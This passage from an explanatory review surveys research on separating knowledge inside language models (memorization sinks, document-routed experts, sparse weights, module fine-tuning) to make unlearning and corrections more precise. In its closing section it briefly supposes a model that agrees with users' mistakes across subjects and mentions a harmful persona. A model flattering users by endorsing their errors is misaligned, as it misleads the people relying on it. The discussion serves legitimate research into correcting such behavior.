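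Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, combined sharing with much finer separation. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article removable. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 others, called sinks. When the model reads an article, the article's title determines which 100 sinks are active. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, but each sink is active for about 75,000 articles.

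No one specifies which facts belong in the sinks. The shared neurons are active for every article, so training on other articles keeps disturbing what those neurons have learned about a rare fact. The sinks for the article containing that fact face much less interference and learn it first, leaving little for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the shared neurons.

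When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article. It kept those that other articles also mentioned, much like a model that had never seen the original. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. The model averaged 56.0 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size, so it showed no measurable loss of ability.

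This approach depends on consistent labels. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the design, reports much weaker isolation when repeated copies of a text often activated different sinks. The units also have to match later removal requests, because a model that can forget any single article can't necessarily forget a person who appears in thousands of them. Ghosal and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both leave open whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

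### Separation without labels

Mixture-of-experts models contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. But Roland and colleagues note that ordinary routers don't reliably send different subjects to different experts. *EMO* (2026) has the router first pick a set of experts for a whole document, and every token in the document must use experts from that set. Most documents stay on one subject, so sets of experts can specialize without anyone labeling the text. The aim is for each set to handle its subject without the other experts.

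Developers can also force most weights to be zero, much as Clune and colleagues encouraged modules by penalizing connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares sparse and ordinary models by their circuits, the smallest parts that can still do a given task. At a similar pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights also have an identifiable purpose, far more than in ordinary models.

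Making a network sparse can also separate behaviors, but it has greater drawbacks. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones were more capable and easier to interpret, but for a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the model less capable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that sparse training takes far more computing power than usual and that the models become hard to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

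Small circuits should leave fewer places where a correction can do damage, but this isn't guaranteed, because two small circuits can still share weights. Roland and colleagues also mention an experiment by Golechha and colleagues, who trained networks to form clusters with few connections between them. The circuits got smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialized by task.

### Fine-tuning only the modules tied to a skill

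Most existing models have no built-in separation, so developers would have to work with whatever modules training produced. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tested whether it helps to fine-tune only the modules tied to a skill. They defined a module as a whole weight matrix, such as one of the three in each MLP block. They used three related models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, with about 7 billion parameters each.

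They had ChatGPT choose from a list of 53 skills, such as working memory and empathy, the ones needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then removed the least important weights for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They combined the two results to link skills to matrices, and used a clustering algorithm to group matrices with similar skills into communities. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on datasets that matched a community's skills, changing either that community, a random set of matrices of the same size, or all the matrices.

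Fine-tuning everything gave the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning the matching community was no better than fine-tuning the random set, even though it changed the weights more. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in language models are spread across the network, and that fine-tuning should take advantage of this instead of targeting fixed modules.

The result suggests that we shouldn't assume a skill's modules are the best place to teach it, but the comparison was a fairly weak test. The random matrices were usually of the same type as the ones they replaced and only one or two layers away, so they may have had similar functions. A whole matrix is also a coarse unit, since Han and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of reasoning mixed in the same layers. Most importantly for corrections, the experiment measured how well the models learned the target task but not how their other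 abilities changed, so changing only the matching modules could still have fewer side effects.

### When the location is known

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of finding the right weights by choosing them in advance. The researchers taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5 percent of the weights in most of the network, with no overlap between groups. They then tried to make the models forget three groups and keep the other three.

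Each unlearning method's score measures how well its weight changes picked out the weights that held the unwanted details. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though the model revealed few of the addresses when asked. A method can therefore suppress an answer while making most of its changes to the wrong weights.

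Next, the researchers used gradient difference, a much simpler method, to change only the weights at the correct locations. This made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, with less damage to its general ability. When the researchers then trained the model on other people's details, fewer email addresses resurfaced than with SimNPO, though the two methods were equally good at keeping phone and driver's license numbers from resurfacing.

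So targeting the right weights can help a lot, but this experiment made them unusually easy to target because the details to forget and the details to keep were in different weights by design. In an ordinary model, the best available guess about where a fact is stored may be wrong, and the fact may not have a location of its own. Boglioni and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the weights that a localization method picked out did not make editing or unlearning more successful.

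### Why a module may be the wrong place to intervene

Ablation doesn't show whether a part has uses that nobody tested, or whether a fault in the model's behavior comes from that part. A developer who wanted to stop a model from writing malware might suppress the code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found, but the model also needs those neurons for math.

Switching off similar modules can have different side effects in different models. In the same experiment, switching off the neurons associated with Chinese lowered a Llama model's accuracy on math problems in English by 10 points more than switching off random neurons did, but it had almost no effect in Mistral-7B. The difference may come from how much math written in Chinese was in each model's training data, though the test was so small that it could partly be chance. Either way, a developer would have to check for side effects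 in each model.

Many unwanted behaviors also aren't confined to one subject. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes in history, medicine and arithmetic. If each module has its own copy of the habit, much as a network in Csordás and colleagues' experiment learned addition twice, the developer has to correct each copy. If the habit comes from a part that all the subjects share, a single correction could reach all of them but could also disturb everything else that part does. Nadaf faced a version of this problem when blocking the harmful persona also kept the model from learning the narrow task.

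Separating subjects could even make such a habit harder to correct, because a fix learned in one subject might not spread to the others. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning each of Wybitul and colleagues' six models to use British spelling, with articles on every subject except biology, and then checking the spelling when the model writes about biology. If separation confines useful changes as well as harmful ones, the most separated models should keep more American spellings in their biology text.
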